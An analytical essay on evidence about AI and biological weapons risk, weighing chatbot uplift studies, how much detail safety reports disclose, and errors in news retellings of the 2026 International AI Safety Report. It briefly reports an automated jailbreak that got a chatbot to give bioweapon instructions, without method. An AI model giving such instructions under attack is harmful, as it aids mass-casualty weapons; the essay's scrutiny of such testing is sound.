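### Evidence too weak for the alarm

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded that published evidence did not justify the attention governments and companies were giving to AI and biological weapons. They examined whether AI might increase the risk through chatbots that help people find information and plan an attack, or through specialised biological tools that help them design something harmful.

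On chatbots, they reviewed four studies:

- Soice and colleagues (2023) asked three groups of three or four students without scientific training to plan an attack with the help of chatbots. They concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but did not compare the students with people who had only the internet.
- RAND researchers (2024) added this comparison in a study of 45 people. Groups with a chatbot and the internet did not write significantly better plans than groups with the internet alone.
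- OpenAI (2024) tested 100 people, half of them biology PhDs and half undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic (2024) reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not give the number of participants or fully report the statistics.

None of the four came from a government institute. AISI had published its first biology scores seven months earlier, but those measured how well models answered questions, not how much they helped people. The paper therefore criticizes the evidence available to governments rather than reviewing their reports. Its complaint about missing methods applies mainly to a company, Anthropic.

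Peppin and colleagues conclude that current chatbots do not "meaningfully increase" the risk of an attack compared with the internet. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports, because a result that is not statistically significant does not show the absence of an effect. RAND's study had 45 people working in groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Peppin and colleagues also write that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. All three studies with this comparison involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they are not fully independent.

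The paper's argument about the later stages is more convincing. Someone who has a good plan still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and must then release the result. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success at these stages. They also considered the risk from biological tools limited, because the tools often performed poorly outside simulations, depended on scarce data and required skilled users.

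The 13 authors called the danger "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Four of them worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers that could benefit if governments worried less about biological risk. Two others worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, so the paper is the closest thing to a review from one of the organisations listed above.

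The 2026 International Report contains a reply to this paper, though possibly not a deliberate one. Bengio and colleagues write that earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect, but were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and became outdated as models improved. A heading in the report describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed", and they ask for larger studies without claiming that newer ones have settled the matter.

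Later results have weakened some of the paper's conclusions. AISI found that AI gave a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone in writing protocols, with an odds ratio of 4.7. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented technical tasks, but that results were more mixed on tasks requiring biological creativity. Both findings concern work done on a computer. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit on their main outcome, so the argument about later stages is still credible.

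Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and expect anyone who warns of a risk to demonstrate it. OpenAI and Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule the risk out. A reader could accept all the results from both sides and still agree with either, depending on how burdensome they think the precautions are and how bad they think an attack would be.

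Peppin and colleagues, among the critics, want researchers to analyse the whole process of making and using a biological weapon and find out where AI helps. The results would be the most informative evidence for policymakers, but also some of the most dangerous to publish, because they would show which steps stop most people. The January 2025 International Report listed evidence about such bottlenecks among the material that remained confidential. Governments may therefore have better evidence than the critics could see, or very little, and the public reports do not show which.

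### Too much detail

A limited search found no published complaints that these reports reveal too much, but this is only weak evidence that the reports are safe. A biosecurity specialist who noticed a dangerous detail would have good reason to tell the institute privately, because a public complaint would draw attackers' attention to the detail. People who think a report reveals too little have no such reason to keep quiet, so published criticism will tend to favour more disclosure even if specialists are evenly divided.

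The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts at AISI used an automated attack to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon. The newspaper "agreed to withhold the name of the AI system for safety reasons". The word "agreed" suggests that someone, most likely AISI, had asked it to, which gives some idea of what people close to the tests consider sensitive. If AISI did ask, this supports the idea that it sometimes withholds a model's name to avoid guiding attackers to a poorly protected product.

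The newspaper did name the weapon, however. It presumably judged that a famous name would tell readers nothing new, while the chatbot's name would tell them which product to try. Bengio and colleagues seem to have made the same judgement when they named a familiar toxin.

Some researchers have also raised the concern about their own work. Scale AI, an AI company, acknowledged that people could misuse the findings of its study, in which novices worked on ten biology tasks for up to 13 hours each. It argued that society has to see such risks to reduce them, and it limited the danger by running the whole study on computers. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the study, but it does not settle how much detail a government should add.

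### How writers retold the 2026 International Report

Comparing news and blog accounts with the originals shows more directly what missing detail does. The Virginia post says OpenAI's o3 made a "qualitative leap" from providing information to providing "tacit, hands-on knowledge". The evidence was o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which involved no laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues do not explain this, and one more clause could have prevented the post's overstatement.

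Missing detail did not cause all the mistakes. The same post warns that systems for designing medicines can design new pathogens "with minimal modification". Bengio and colleagues describe a tool that needed only trivial changes, but it predicted the toxicity of molecules, and the change made it look for more toxic ones. They discuss pathogen design separately, and the writer seems to have combined the two findings.

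In an analysis for the research group BISI that shares the Report's title, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) mentions that researchers used AI to generate a significantly modified virus. Fattahi leaves out that the virus infects bacteria rather than humans, which Bengio and colleagues call an "important caveat". The Virginia post is more alarmed in tone but includes the caveat.

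Fattahi's summary also states that 23% of high-performing biological tools have "misuse potential", but the Report's wording is "high misuse potential". Omitting "high" makes the finding sound milder than it was. If "misuse potential" also covers the tools that the Global Risk Index rated Amber, the share is 49%. The Report does not mention the Amber group, so a reader could not have noticed the difference.

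Both writers conclude that restricting biological tools is "nearly impossible" without hampering research, while Bengio and colleagues only call it "difficult". The two writers' sentences are nearly identical and appeared a day apart, so they may not have reached this reading independently. The stronger wording could persuade a policymaker not to try restricting the tools.

Some accounts are safer because they contain less detail. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, from the law firm Covington, explains that AI can help with laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, and that the effect on real-world risk is very uncertain. It gives no figures on biology and misstates nothing. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* covers extortion, cyberattacks and disinformation but omits biological and chemical weapons entirely, so its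 readers would not know that the Report had a section on them.

### How writers retold the Trends Report

Transformer misreads the odds ratio in the Trends Report as "almost five times more likely". It also writes that AISI tested novices' ability to write protocols "in a real-world wet lab", but AISI reports laboratory checks only for "select" protocols written by AI models and does not say that it tried any of the novices' protocols.

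AISI is partly responsible for the mistake about the laboratory. Its executive summary says that the models' protocols "have since been proven feasible to implement in a wet lab", and the qualifier "select" appears only in the main text. Hyperight also repeats AISI's claim that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. AISI explains later that this refers to the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete. Busy writers take their facts from the summary, so a qualification that appears only in the main text may reach very few readers.

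Reporters drew opposite conclusions from AISI's findings on safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that safeguards appeared to be improving, while Werner (2025), in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, wrote that they still lagged behind growing risks. Both readings have support in the report, because AISI found much stronger protection against biological misuse in some systems and much less progress elsewhere. It also warned that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on what is measured. If AISI had named the systems, writers could have reported which products had improved instead of choosing an overall verdict.

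The table adds three errors to the clearest ones above and shows whether the original contained the missing detail. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) is a blog post about the International Report.

| Account | What it states or implies | What the original contains | Was the correcting detail there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* | A test showed hands-on knowledge | A result on troubleshooting, with no description of the test | No |
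| Fattahi | AI generated a modified virus | The virus infects bacteria, not humans | Yes |
| Intelligibberish | In a heading, companies "couldn't release" some models | Companies released them with extra safeguards | Yes |
| Transformer | Novices were almost five times more likely to succeed | An odds ratio of 4.7 without success rates | No |
| Transformer | AISI tested novices' ability in a laboratory | Laboratory checks of "select" AI-written protocols | Only in part |
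| AI CERTs | The time needed to breach protections rose forty-fold | A comparison of two systems, for biological misuse only | Yes |
| Hyperight | Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from 10% to 50% in one year | The 10% figure dates from early 2024, well over a year earlier | Yes |

More detail would clearly have helped in two of the seven cases and probably in a third. In the other four, the writer had the information but left it out or contradicted it. These examples were hand-picked from a few accounts, so they do not show how common each kind of error is. They suggest that adding detail prevents some misunderstandings, especially of statistics, but not careless ones.

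Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, an account of AISI's first results, could report the conditions the human experts worked under because AISI had published them in May 2024. The Trends Report did not give the conditions for its biology scores, so nobody could report those.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

We found no study that measured how adding or removing detail changes what readers of these reports believe or what attackers can do. The cases for publishing more or less detail both depend mostly on argument and a few examples.

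Researchers could fairly easily measure how the missing success rates affect readers. They could give one group of officials only AISI's odds ratio and another group the odds ratio with the success rates, then ask both how many novices out of 100 would succeed with AI. Officials with only the odds ratio could defend any answer from 5 to 82, depending on whether they assumed that 1% or 50% of novices succeed without AI. If the second group gave more accurate answers and made different policy choices, that would show that the missing rates matter. The experiment could use invented numbers, so it would reveal nothing about weapons.

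The effect on risk is much harder to measure, because nobody can ethically give would-be attackers two versions of a report. The closest work is AISI's test, published in October 2026, of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. It addresses a similar question about how much restricting access to a tool protects people when the developer has published a description of it. But it concerns research papers, which usually contain far more technical detail than a government report.

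AISI could adapt the idea to its own reports with a harmless task such as its petunia protocol. It could ask people to write the protocol after reading a general description of the test, a sample question or part of the marking criteria, and compare how much each helped. If the sample question made no difference, AISI would have better grounds for publishing one. The result might not hold for a dangerous task, but institutes now decide what to withhold without even this much evidence.
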